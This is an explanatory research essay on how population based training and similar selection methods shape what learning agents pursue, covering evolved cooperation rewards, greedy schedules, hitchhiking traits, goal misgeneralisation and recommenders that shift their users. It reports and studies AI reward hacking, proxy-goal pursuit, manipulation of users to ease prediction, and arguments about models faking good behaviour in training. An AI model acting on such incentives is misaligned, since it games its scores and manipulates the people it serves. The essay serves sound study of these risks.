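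In one game, Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect. Apples grow in a field, but only if somebody regularly leaves it to clean a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather someone else did it. In the other game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. All the players do better if everyone holds back, but each player gains more by picking quickly.

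Every agent trained on the sum of two rewards, r = rᴱ + u. The first, rᴱ, is what the agent earns in the game. The second, u, comes from a neural network with two hidden units, whose inputs are how well each of the five players has been doing recently. PBT altered this network's weights by adding or subtracting 0.1. Unlike the percentage changes in Capture the Flag, these changes can turn a positive weight negative, so an agent could evolve to like or dislike the success of others.

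The experiment varied who shared a reward network, whose points determined its fitness, and who played with whom:

| Reward network | Fitness of the reward network | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Random | Total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | – | Similar in cooperativeness | No better |
| One per agent | Agent's own points | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
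| One per agent | Agent's own points | Similar in cooperativeness | Very good in both |
| Same one for all five players | Group's total points | Random | Very good in both |

The 400 points in Harvest are what the players get if everyone picks as fast as possible. In Cleanup, the ability to evolve a concern for others did not improve results when each agent was selected on its own points and played with random partners. Wang and colleagues conclude that separate reward networks tend to evolve selfishly.

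As a simplified example, suppose that a player who cleans gives up 10 apples it could have picked and adds 20 that the five players share equally. The cleaner gets four of the 20 back and is six apples worse off, while the group is 10 better off. An internal reward that makes its owner clean therefore lowers the owner's score, and copying removes it. If all five players have that reward, each gives up 10 apples and gets 20, so a reward network scored on the group's total gains 50. Matching similar players also favors cleaning, even if each agent is scored only on its own apples, because an agent in a group of cleaners ends up with 10 more apples than an agent in a group that never cleans.

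Which motive spreads therefore depends on whose return the outer loop scores and on whether the agents that have the motive receive its benefits. The game against one's past self could produce cooperation under individual scores because the bonus stayed in the cooperator's own environment. In Cleanup, most of the benefit of cleaning goes to players who may not clean at all, so copying favours them.

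The second row of the table shows that sorting agents by cooperativeness did nothing unless they had reward networks, even though PBT was copying the weights of agents that did well. Wang and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that, without an internal reward, gradient descent trained every agent to collect apples for itself and so away from cleaning, whatever weights it had inherited. If a copy also inherited an internal reward that favored cleaning, further training would have reinforced the cleaning.

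The version with shared reward networks supports the same conclusion. Its outer loop still copied the agents' policies according to their individual points, which should have favoured any policy that let others clean. Cooperation lasted anyway, so training on the evolved reward apparently had a stronger effect than selection against cooperation.

The version with shared networks makes two changes at once. It gives all five players the same reward, and it uses the group's total to decide that reward's fitness. In the calculation with apples, scoring the group would favour cleaning even if only one player had the reward, but the advantage would be 10 apples instead of 50, which would be harder to detect among the other influences on a game's total. The experiment does not test group scoring with only one player having the reward. It also gives the reward networks perfect information about how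 well the other players are doing, which an agent would rarely have outside a simulation.

The evolved networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. The Harvest networks combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a more complicated preference that also guards against others picking too much. Both networks produced high scores for the group, but with different motives that an observer could not have identified from the scores alone.

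### A score that changes with the rivals

Throughout training, the outer loop in Capture the Flag scored agents by their probability of winning. But that probability depended on an agent's opponents, which were other members of the population, so what the score measured changed as the population changed.

In a hypothetical game with three styles of play, guards beat raiders 70% of the time, raiders beat builders 70% of the time, and builders beat guards 70% of the time. Two agents of the same style each win half their games. In a population with 80% raiders and 10% of each other style, a guard wins 64% of its games, so the outer loop copies guards and whatever internal reward makes them guard. In a population with 80% builders and 10% of each other style, the same guard wins 36%, even though its weights, its reward and the scoring rule are unchanged.

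A score of this kind can't show progress either. Every game has a winner and a loser, or a draw that counts as half a win for each side, so if agents play equally often, their average win rate is always one half. The two terms in the Price equation for win rate must then cancel. Selection raises the average by copying winners, and the stronger opposition that results lowers it by the same amount. To tell whether the agents are improving, researchers need a fixed reference point. Jaderberg and colleagues used scripted opponents, giving one of them a rating of 1,000, and also tested the agents against people.

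Selection also can't correct a weakness that no member of the population exploits. Two professional game testers played against a pair of the finished agents on one complicated map the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by drawing maps of the agents' preferred routes and coordinating by voice to avoid those routes. This did not work when the map changed every game, and the testers won only 25% of those games even after 12 hours of practice. Within the population, predictable routes had presumably done the agents little harm, because no opponent studied them.

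*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applies a similar method to simulated soccer with realistic physics. Each player controls a simple body with three numbers and learns independently, without the central training that some earlier work needed for coordination. The training reward has a separate channel for each kind of partial success, and PBT adjusts the weight on each one.

Separate reward channels let the population change how much weight each reward gets. In soccer, a reward for getting near the ball might help players that can't yet kick it, but distract them once they need to spread out. As in Capture the Flag, the most useful weights depend both on what a player can already do and on how well its opponents play. The weights PBT reaches by the end of training are therefore suited to the opponents at that time and may not suit others.

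### When the difference becomes a fault

In the optimal reward problem, an internal reward counts as useful if a learner scores higher after training on it than after training on the score itself. This depends on the learner, how long it has to learn, and the range of environments, so a change in any of these can make a helpful reward harmful.

The novelty reward is the simplest case. It helps an agent that can't remember where it has looked. If someone gave that agent a good memory or let it see the worm, a reward only for eating would be better. But its internal reward would still give more than six times as much for an action it has not used for 20 steps as for a meal, and its new abilities could help it pursue novelty more effectively. The novelty reward would become harmful because the agent had improved, even though the reward itself had not changed.

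An internal reward can also be too strong. In the first experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent's fitness depended only on how often it ate. Drinking mattered only because a thirsty agent could not eat, and an agent that drank had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best reward for eating alone included a penalty for being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, and performance dropped quickly when the penalty was larger or smaller. Agents with a stronger aversion to thirst spent more of their lives not thirsty but ate less.

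The right size for that penalty depends on the environment, such as how quickly thirst returns. If thirst stopped interfering with eating, every trip to the water would be wasted, but an agent still learning from its old reward would keep making them. If the outer loop were still running, agents with a weaker penalty would eat more and replace the others, but once it stops, nothing checks the internal reward against fitness.

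This is the risk in using PBT to find rewards for a system that will keep learning later, and it applies to current practice. Lee and colleagues trained policies for robot hands in simulation and ranked them by success rate. The ranking could keep the altered training rewards in line with success only in simulation, because the comparisons ended before the policies reached real machines. If a robot then kept training with its last reward settings, it would be using the ones that had worked in the simulator.

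An internal reward optimised for one environment can still work well in another. Sorg and colleagues tested this in two grids where an agent ate worms, each containing something the agent's model could not represent. One had a dark room where the agent could not tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both, the best reward included a penalty for entering places where the model made bad predictions. With the reward optimised for the dark-room grid, the agent in the windy grid ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 using the reward optimised for the windy grid and 0.034 using a reward for eating alone.

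That reward transferred well because it addressed a weakness of the agent, which the agent still had in the new grid. A penalty tuned to a feature of one environment, like the speed at which thirst returns, is less likely to transfer. This distinction can help predict whether an evolved reward will transfer, but applying it requires some knowledge of why the reward helped, and a PBT run records only that the agents using it scored well.

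The fetch test gives some evidence from a larger system. Fetch has no opponents, so only four of the 13 events can happen, and these don't include the tags and opposing captures whose weights had doubled. Agents trained on the full game still carried home 23 or 37 flags, depending on their type of memory, seven fewer in each case than similar agents trained on fetch itself. This modest gap can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the two groups had also practised different games.

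Once training has stopped, as it had in that test, the internal reward no longer directly influences the agent. The agent acts on its weights, which hold only what the reward taught it under the old conditions. An agent that plans has another layer between its reward and its behaviour. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory forum post, explains that such agents generally judge a plan by a learned value function, which estimates future reward, rather than by the reward function itself. Training makes this estimate accurate in familiar situations, but it diverges from the actual reward in situations unlike those in training.

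The reward table is therefore an incomplete guide to what an agent will pursue, even when it is short enough to read. A better test would be to move the Capture the Flag agents to fetch and continue training them there, some with their evolved tables and some with a reward for captures alone. If the first group fell behind as training went on, the evolved reward would be the cause. If both groups soon matched the agents that had trained on fetch from the beginning, habit alone would explain the seven missing flags.

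## How do greed, luck and copying carry unintended traits along?

The internal rewards in Capture the Flag spread because agents that had them won more games. Other traits can spread without helping the population, and some spread even though they lower its final performance. A common example is a learning rate that falls too early.

### Gains before the next comparison

A high learning rate moves a network's weights in large steps, which makes progress fast but also keeps knocking the weights away from good values. Lowering the rate removes much of this noise, so the score rises at once, but further progress is slower. Good hand-made schedules therefore keep the rate high for a large part of training. When Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) let PBT set the rate for an image classifier in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, PBT lowered it from the start.

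Suppose a network's error has two parts. One is noise, which adds 10 points at a high learning rate and 1 point at a low one. The other starts at 50 points and shrinks by 10% per interval at the high rate, but by only 1% at the low rate.

| Intervals trained | Error at the high rate | Error at the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 27.4 | 46.2 |
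| 20 | 16.1 | 41.9 |

An outer loop copies the low-rate learner if it compares the two after one or two intervals, but the high-rate learner if it waits for three. A much better plan is to train at the high rate for 20 intervals and then switch to the low one, which reduces the error to 7 within one interval of the switch. Once the low rate has spread, PBT can't easily get back to the high one, because a copy with a raised rate immediately becomes noisy again and drops to the bottom of the ranking.

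Selection favors whatever improves results before the next comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this could make learners less short-sighted than their designers intended. With learning rates, it reduces the later performance that the designers wanted, because the next comparison comes long before the end of the run.

Dalibard and Jaderberg measured the harm from greedy selection on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. Each population had 50 learners, and every 2,400 steps the bottom quarter copied members of the top quarter. After each run, they traced the schedule that had produced the best learner and used it to train a new network from scratch. The PBT schedules gave an average test accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Since the new networks inherited no weights, the gap must come from the schedules.

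Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. One group runs ordinary PBT. The others score each member by how well its weights train afterwards. A separate learner, called an evaluator, copies the member's weights, takes its hyperparameters from the best learner in the next, greedier group, and trains for a while. The method compares evaluators over stretches where they perform similarly, and gives a higher score to the member whose evaluator improved faster. If an evaluator also does significantly better than the greedier learner, that learner copies the evaluator's weights. A network can therefore pass through each group's settings in turn, from the least greedy to the greediest.

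The FIRE PBT schedules reached 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. On two simulated walking tasks, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher final scores than both PBT and random search, though with only three runs of each. It assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

Doulazmi and colleagues consider that assumption quite strong and measure long-term performance directly. Their Multiple-Frequencies PBT divides 32 learners into four groups of eight, which compare learners every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If a learner in a slower group does better than one in a faster group, the faster group can copy that learner's weights and hyperparameters. When a slower group copies from a faster one, it takes only the weights, so it doesn't inherit a learning rate that has fallen too early.

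They tested the method on simulated bodies that learn to move. The table gives average rewards over the middle half of seven runs. Random search here means 32 learners that never copy one another.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple-Frequencies PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
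| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT beat random search on three tasks after 50 million steps but trailed it on four after a billion. On Walker2D, PBT's score rose only about 1% over the last 950 million steps, while random search's more than doubled. One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. That task rewards some behaviors, such as running on one leg, that an agent can improve on only by doing worse for a while.

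The best interval also differs between tasks. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran ordinary PBT at each of their four intervals, 50 million steps worked best on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the interval during the run. It first compares learners every 1% of the training budget, and whenever progress stalls, it restarts the population and doubles the interval. At each restart, half of the networks get new random weights, and the rest keep their old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size and mixed with noise.

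With populations of eight on eight tasks, this method did better than five earlier versions of PBT with untuned intervals. After tuning, which took four times as much computing, one earlier version had a slightly higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other four remained significantly worse. FIRE PBT came last, probably because a population of eight is too small to divide into groups.

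All three studies measured performance, so they don't show how a longer interval affects what learners pursue. Longer intervals made failures rarer in the prisoner's dilemma test, but they could make failures more common when learners inherit an internal reward.

### Lucky scores

The outer loop copies learners with high measured scores, and those scores are partly luck. Suppose 40 learners are equally good, and the reward from a single episode has a standard deviation of 30 points. Jaderberg and colleagues averaged over ten episodes for their game agents, which here would reduce the standard deviation to 30/√10, or about 9.5. The eight highest averages will typically exceed the learners' true value by about 13 points, but this advantage disappears when those eight play ten new episodes.

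If the learners do differ, part of a high score is real. Let V be the variance of their true scores and N the variance of the measurement noise, both normally distributed. A learner's expected true advantage over the population average is then

V / (V + N) × its measured advantage.

When V and N are equal, a learner that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points better than the mean. Longer evaluation shrinks this overestimate. Doulazmi and colleagues average over 512 episodes, which makes the typical error about one-seventh of what it would be with ten episodes.

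Luck during training is different because an agent that happens to find a good route early can learn from it, and the improvement can last in its weights. Jaderberg and colleagues consider it a strength of PBT that copying spreads such discoveries through the population. Doulazmi and colleagues tested this by giving all 32 learners the same fixed hyperparameters and copying only weights. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, this did better than 32 separate runs. PBT can therefore improve results without tuning hyperparameters, by spreading the weights of learners whose training went well.

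### When a risky setting spreads

Selection can also favour a setting because its results are variable. In the model in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, the chance of being copied is proportional to the exponential of the score F, and settings spread according to their effective fitness, the logarithm of the average of e^F. If the scores under a setting are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, completing the square in the integral gives

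average of e^F = e^(m + v/2), so effective fitness = m + v/2.

Suppose setting A has a mean score of 0.95 and a variance of 0.6, while setting B has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. Their effective fitnesses are 1.25 and 1.10. On average, a learner under A gets about 1.16 times as many copies as one under B, so A spreads. In this model, the weights no longer depend on their starting point by the next comparison, so a lucky learner's copies keep its risky setting but not its high score. As A takes over, the population's average score falls towards 0.95.

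This result depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but the effective fitnesses become 0.098 and 0.101, and B spreads instead.

The outcome also depends on the selection rule. The formula m + v/2 applies to exponential selection when the model discards learners regardless of their scores. The paper also describes a variant that discards learners with probability proportional to e^(−F), so weak learners are more likely to be removed. If A and B start with equal shares of the population under that rule, A gets 54% of the copies but 56% of the removals, so its share declines.

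Truncation selection, the usual rule in PBT, gives a similar result. With equal shares, 25.2% of A's learners land in the top fifth and 27.5% in the bottom fifth, compared with 14.8% and 12.5% of B's. A's higher variance means that more of its learners get copied, but also that more get replaced. B has the higher mean and gains share, so we shouldn't expect ordinary PBT to favour risk just because exponential selection does.

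The end of a run is an exception. PBT returns the learner with the highest recorded score, so bad results no longer count against a risky setting. The overestimate is also largest then. Among 40 equally good learners, the highest score is on average about 2.2 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.4 for the top eight.

### Traits that come with the winner

When a learner does well, PBT copies all its weights, including those that had nothing to do with its success. Suppose 20 agents are learning to run mazes, and the outer loop replaces the bottom four with copies of the top four after each round. One lineage holds the top four places because its agents recognise dead ends early. These agents also turn left whenever two corridors look equally good, which has never helped or hurt them.

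If the lineage keeps the top four places and the bottom four agents always come from outside it, the lineage grows from 4 agents to 8, 12, 16 and then 20. It fills the population in four rounds, and the habit of turning left spreads with it, through what biologists call hitchhiking.

All the top agents turn left and none of the bottom ones do, so by the Price equation the share of agents with this habit rises by 20 percentage points per round, although turning left never affected a score. After the fourth round all the agents have the habit, and selection can no longer act on it. If left turns lower scores in a later maze, the habit can disappear only if further training removes it, or if some agents happen to lose it and selection then spreads their weights.

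Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two real populations, one of image generators and one of Atari agents. In each, every final learner descended from a single initial learner. Some large side branches survived for a long time before dying out, so these takeovers were much slower than the one in the example.

A single common ancestor doesn't show that the ancestor was better than the others. The number of founders with surviving descendants can never rise, and it would fall even if scores were random. In a population of 45 under truncation selection with random scores, two randomly chosen learners have about a 1.3% chance per round of coming from the same learner in the previous round. At that rate, a standard approximation from population genetics predicts that the whole population would trace back to one ancestor after about 150 rounds on average. The image generators had about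 200 rounds. The trees are good evidence that copying concentrates a population, but they don't show how much of that concentration was due to merit.

Someone who trains 20 agents separately and keeps the best one also gets that agent's irrelevant habits. PBT makes this choice many times in one run, so a lineage can also pick up new habits between rounds and carry them along. It also removes the agents that lack these habits and would have shown that they were unnecessary.

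Concentration can measurably reduce performance. Doulazmi and colleagues tested PBT on weights alone, with all the hyperparameters fixed. It beat separate runs on two tasks but did worse than them on the others. A learning rate that fell too early could not have caused the worse results, because the learning rate was fixed. They attribute those results to repeated copying, which left the population with too few different solutions to build on.

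### Goals that earn the same score

A learner's aims can hitchhike in the same way if learners with different aims earn the same score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how this could happen in networks that run their own search, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that does best on some internal criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. This search happens inside the trained network, whereas PBT's outer loop operates on whole networks from outside.

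Let O_base be the objective used in training, O_mesa the network's own criterion, and π_θ the policy of a network with weights θ. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

θ\* = the θ that maximises E[O_base(π_θ)],

where π_θ is the policy that maximises E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The first line depends on the mesa-objective only through the policy it produces, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score.

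Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave identically until they meet a blue door. In another example from the paper, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and reward depends only on the lamp. Because of the delay, an agent can learn that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that seeks button presses and one that seeks light both press as often as they can, so selection can't distinguish them. More informative training data doesn't help if the agents still behave the same way.

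These cases are hypothetical, but the same problem can arise in PBT agents that do no internal search. A learner's pursued objective is closer to what the paper calls a behavioural objective. If two pursued objectives earn the same score, the outer loop can't select between them, and copying spreads whichever one the winning lineage has.

Greedy selection could make this worse. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network tends to become competent at pursuing a proxy, something that usually goes along with the intended goal, before it learns to pursue the goal itself. Pursuing the proxy is simpler because the network doesn't have to work out how the proxy relates to the goal. With short intervals between selections, PBT might overwrite learners that were slowly developing the intended goal with copies of learners that had already mastered the proxy. Gradient descent could still correct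 the proxy later, but nobody has tested whether it would.

### Evidence that trained agents pursue proxies

Experiments without PBT show that agents with equal scores can have different aims. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When it appeared elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

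In another test, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in mazes with more chests than keys. When tested with more keys than chests, they often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed their reward.

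Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the basic result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy instead of the true goal when the two rarely call for different behaviour. Let α be the share of training levels in which they do, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at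 this agent. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

In two of their environments, agents failed until about 10% of levels separated the two goals, while in the third 1% was enough. They also tried training that favours levels with high regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores its true goal has high regret wherever the proxy misleads it, so it gets more practice on those levels. When the best possible return was known exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked at every non-zero share of such levels they tested, down to 0.001%. When returns were estimated, it did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests.

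A low share of such levels is also a problem for PBT's outer loop. If 2% of levels separate two goals and a score averages ten episodes, 82% of scores include no such level. The scores would therefore provide little information about which goal a learner pursues, even where 2% is enough for gradient descent to correct the goal.

Critics object to a stronger claim, that most learners with good scores will have the wrong goal because wrong goals outnumber right ones. Hubinger and colleagues argue this for mesa-optimisers when training can't distinguish between many objectives. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes a related argument in Carlsmith's report, that AI systems are likely to fake good behaviour because so many goals could lead them to do it. Similar counting would predict that neural networks almost always fail on new data, because far more of the functions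 that fit the training examples fail on new data than succeed. In practice networks often generalise well, so the number of possible outcomes is a poor guide to which one training will reach. Defenders reply that developers found ways to prevent such failures only after much work, and have no comparable methods for goals.

The CoinRun results support part of each position. The agents learned a wrong goal, but it was a simple one that had always coincided with the reward, and the failure was consistent across training runs with different random starting points. How easy a goal was to learn apparently mattered more than how many goals would have fitted the training rewards.

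The weaker claim, that a high score does not identify the goal behind it, still holds despite these objections. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* bases several rival predictions on this claim. An AI might want reward, have a collection of context-dependent habits or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and in each case it could behave in ways that reinforcement learning rates highly. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

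Copying can change what a population pursues only if the agents' goals also differ. If every agent learns to run right, it makes no difference which lineage wins. The effect therefore depends on how much goals vary among separately trained agents with similar scores. The consistent failures in CoinRun suggest that in some tasks they hardly vary at all.

### How to measure drift by copying

None of these PBT experiments measured whether copying changes what a population pursues. Doulazmi and colleagues came closest with their weights-only test, which isolated copying but measured only reward.

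A direct test would start with a task where two features always occur together, such as a colour and a shape, and where separately trained agents end up pursuing different ones. Researchers would train 20 agents until their scores were similar, then test each on levels that separate the features. They must not use those test results in training or selection. They would then train the same 20 agents further in three separate runs: one without copying, one with copying by score, and one with the same amount of copying between randomly chosen agents. They would keep all hyperparameters fixed and would need to repeat the experiment with perhaps 50 populations.

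Suppose a fifth of the agents pursue shape at the start and further training doesn't change this. Without copying, each population would stay mixed. If the goals merely hitchhike, about a fifth of the populations with copying would end up pursuing only shape and the rest only colour. The average share of agents pursuing shape across all 50 populations would barely change, so a researcher who ran only one population could easily mistake chance for a systematic effect.

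If copying by score moved that average and random copying did not, selection would be favouring one of the goals, perhaps because agents learn it faster. Researchers could check whether greed was responsible by repeating the test with longer intervals, since an advantage from faster learning should shrink as slower learners get time to catch up. Finally, they could also train all the populations on a few levels that separate the features. Populations that had lost every agent with the intended goal would have to relearn it by gradient descent, while mixed populations could also recover it by copying.

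## Does the effect appear beyond the smallest tests?

The learners in the unit tests had only one or two adjustable numbers and almost nothing to learn. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* also tests whether PBT has the same effect on a network with a fuller task. In this test, a recommender on a simulated news site predicts what visitors will click, and its choices affect who comes back and what they like.

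### A simulated news site

The site has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which sets how often its members visit, and an interest W(x, y) in every article type y. Each time step has four parts:

1. The simulation draws a visitor, with the probability of type x proportional to e^g(x).
2. The recommender sees the visitor's type and puts one article, ŷ, in the top position.
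3. The visitor clicks an article, with the probability of y proportional to e^W(x, y).
4. The visitor's type becomes more interested in the article it was shown, and more or less loyal depending on how much it liked that article.

The changes in the last part are

g(x) ← g(x) + α₁ W(x, ŷ),

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂,

after which the simulation rescales the type's interests so that their squares add up to 1. In the main experiment α₁ was 0.03 and α₂ was 0.003. The loyalty rule represents self-selection, since people return to sites that show them what they like. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe something they have seen before.

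Suppose a user type has an interest of 0.8 in sport, 0.6 in politics and none in anything else. Showing this type a sports article adds 0.024 to its loyalty, which raises the odds that the next visitor is of this type by about 2.4%. Its interest in sport rises only to 0.801. Raising that interest to 0.9 takes about 125 showings, and by then the odds that the next visitor is of this type have grown about 24-fold, if the other types' loyalty hasn't changed. The mix of users therefore changes much faster than their interests do.

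The click does not depend on the article shown at the same step, so the recommender can't use that article to make its current prediction correct. The articles it shows can only make later clicks easier to predict, by narrowing a user type's interests or by filling the site with predictable users. As in the unit tests, ordinary training gives the learner no credit for this.

The recommender was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. Each trial used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and all the copies started with the same users. Under PBT, the outer loop compared the learners' accuracy every 10 steps and replaced the weights of the worse learners with those of the better ones. It did not alter any hyperparameters, so any difference from ordinary training comes from copying weights. PBT left each copy of the site in place,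 so a copied network made recommendations to users whom another learner had already influenced. The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds for both.

### Faster learning or a revealed incentive?

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The users' interests and the mix of users also shifted faster, and the interests changed more overall. One user type usually made up the site's entire user base within a few hundred steps.

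Some of this would happen even if PBT only sped up learning. A recommender that knows what its visitors like will show it to them, which makes them more loyal and more interested in the same thing. The paper therefore also compares PBT with ordinary training at equal accuracy. It measures the change in interests by the angle between a user type's original and current interests, and the change in the user mix by the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. PBT caused more shift than ordinary training above about 60% accuracy, and less below it. The paper concludes that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

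That reading is reasonable, but the pattern could have other causes. PBT reaches any given low accuracy sooner, when users have had less time to change, which could explain why it caused less shift there. At high accuracy, the shift may be raising the accuracy, because a site that has already narrowed to one type of user is easier to predict. A cleaner comparison would rank the learners by their accuracy on a separate set of simulated users who never change, so that shifting the site's users would bring no advantage in selection. If PBT still produced extra shift, the likely cause would be faster learning. If the extra shift disappeared, the likely cause would be the incentive to shift users.

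The 60% figure is also hard to reconcile with the published equations. Ten interests whose squares add up to 1 can't differ enough for any article's click probability to exceed about 24%, so no recommender can be more accurate than that in the long run. The simulation must have included something the equations leave out, such as a factor that sharpens users' choices, or measured accuracy in some other way. The comparison with ordinary training may still hold, but a simulation rebuilt from the equations would never reach the range in which PBT caused more shift.

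The researchers also acknowledge that the shift is built into the simulation, so every recommender causes some, and the finding concerns only how much PBT adds. The results kept the same general pattern only when the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers suggest that the outer loop benefits only if interests change slowly, because a change in interests makes what the network has learned out of date. They call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". Context swapping, which worked in the unit tests, did not noticeably reduce the shift here.

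The studies of real users that the paper cites partly support its assumptions. In one, seeing a fake news story once made people more likely to believe it, unless the claim was wildly implausible. In another, the range of items that a recommender offered its users narrowed over time. A study of 50,000 American internet users found that heavier use of social media and search engines was associated with both more exposure to opposing views and greater ideological distance between users. All of this research predates 2020, and none of it compares recommenders chosen by selection with recommenders trained in other ways. It bears on whether recommendations can change people, which the simulation assumes, but not on whether PBT would make recommenders change people more.

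### Predictions that change what they predict

Since 2020, a separate line of theory has studied this kind of feedback under the name performative prediction. Its central idea is that the data depend on the predictor in use. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when people act on the predictions of a model with weights θ. There are then two different senses in which a model can be the best one:

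- A model is *stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it itself gives rise to, taking those data as given.
- A model is *optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the other model would give rise to.

For example, suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 leaves the average outcome at zero but reduces its variance to 1 − θ. The expected squared error is then

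θ² + 1 − θ.

A forecaster who collects fresh data and refits always finds an average of 0, so the stable forecast is 0, with an error of 1. The optimal forecast is 0.5. It describes the average outcome less well, but its error is only 0.75 because it makes the outcomes less variable.

Retraining on new data can settle at a stable forecast without reaching the optimal one. An outer loop can find the optimal forecast if each learner forecasts for its own group of people. Learners whose forecasts are near 0.5 have the lowest measured errors, so the outer loop copies them, while gradient descent keeps moving their forecasts back towards zero. The prediction problem in the unit tests has the same structure, except that the reduction in variance comes one step later.

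Performative prediction gives a precise way to describe what a predictor gains from its influence. The work on hidden incentives examines whether a training method leads a learner to pursue that gain. Auto-induced distributional shift is also slightly broader than performative prediction, because it covers agents that act as well as models that predict. In both frameworks, the optimal model is not necessarily the desirable one.

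### Selection among large models

Developers now apply several forms of selection to models that are far larger than the simulated recommender. They differ in ways that matter for whether the earlier results carry over:

| Case | What does the selecting | What the next round inherits | Score | Gradient training between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT on language models | A fixed rule that compares 8 or 16 learners | Weights and some hyperparameters | Accuracy or tasks completed on validation data | Yes |
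| Evolution strategies | A weighted average over about 30 altered copies | One model, moved towards the better copies | The task's reward | No |
| Evolutionary merging | A search over ways to combine existing models | A mixture of several models' weights | Usually accuracy on chosen tasks | Usually none |
| Self-modifying agents | A rule that picks parents from an archive | The agent's program code | Share of coding tasks solved | No |
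| The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | OpenAI's staff | The model that users get | Several tests and user trials | Yes |

Only the first row is PBT as it is normally defined. The other rows can show what selection does to large models, but they support conclusions about PBT only by analogy.

Ordinary reward hacking is also easy to mistake for an effect of selection. If a program that checks answers has a flaw, gradient descent can teach a single model to exploit it without an outer loop. Suppose each of eight learners has a 10% chance of finding such a flaw during training. If they train separately, 10% of them exploit it on average. The chance that at least one finds it is 57%, and with PBT, copying can then spread the exploit to all eight.

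But a developer who trains eight learners separately and keeps the one with the highest score also has a 57% chance of ending up with one that exploits the flaw. Copying makes a bigger difference when tricks build on one another. Suppose there is another flaw that each learner has a 10% chance of finding in the second half of training. With eight separate runs, the chance that at least one learner exploits both flaws is 7.7%. If copying spreads any learner's discovery of the first flaw to all eight by the halfway point, the chance rises to 32%. So to show that selection adds something, researchers need to compare it with an equal number of separate runs, including the best of them.

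### PBT on language models

Xu and colleagues made that comparison for performance. Besides the logic puzzles, they trained models on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, and on two simulated worlds where an agent runs errands using email, calendars and shopping apps. The models had four or nine billion parameters. On all four sets of tasks, PBT did better on average than separate runs with the same computing budget.

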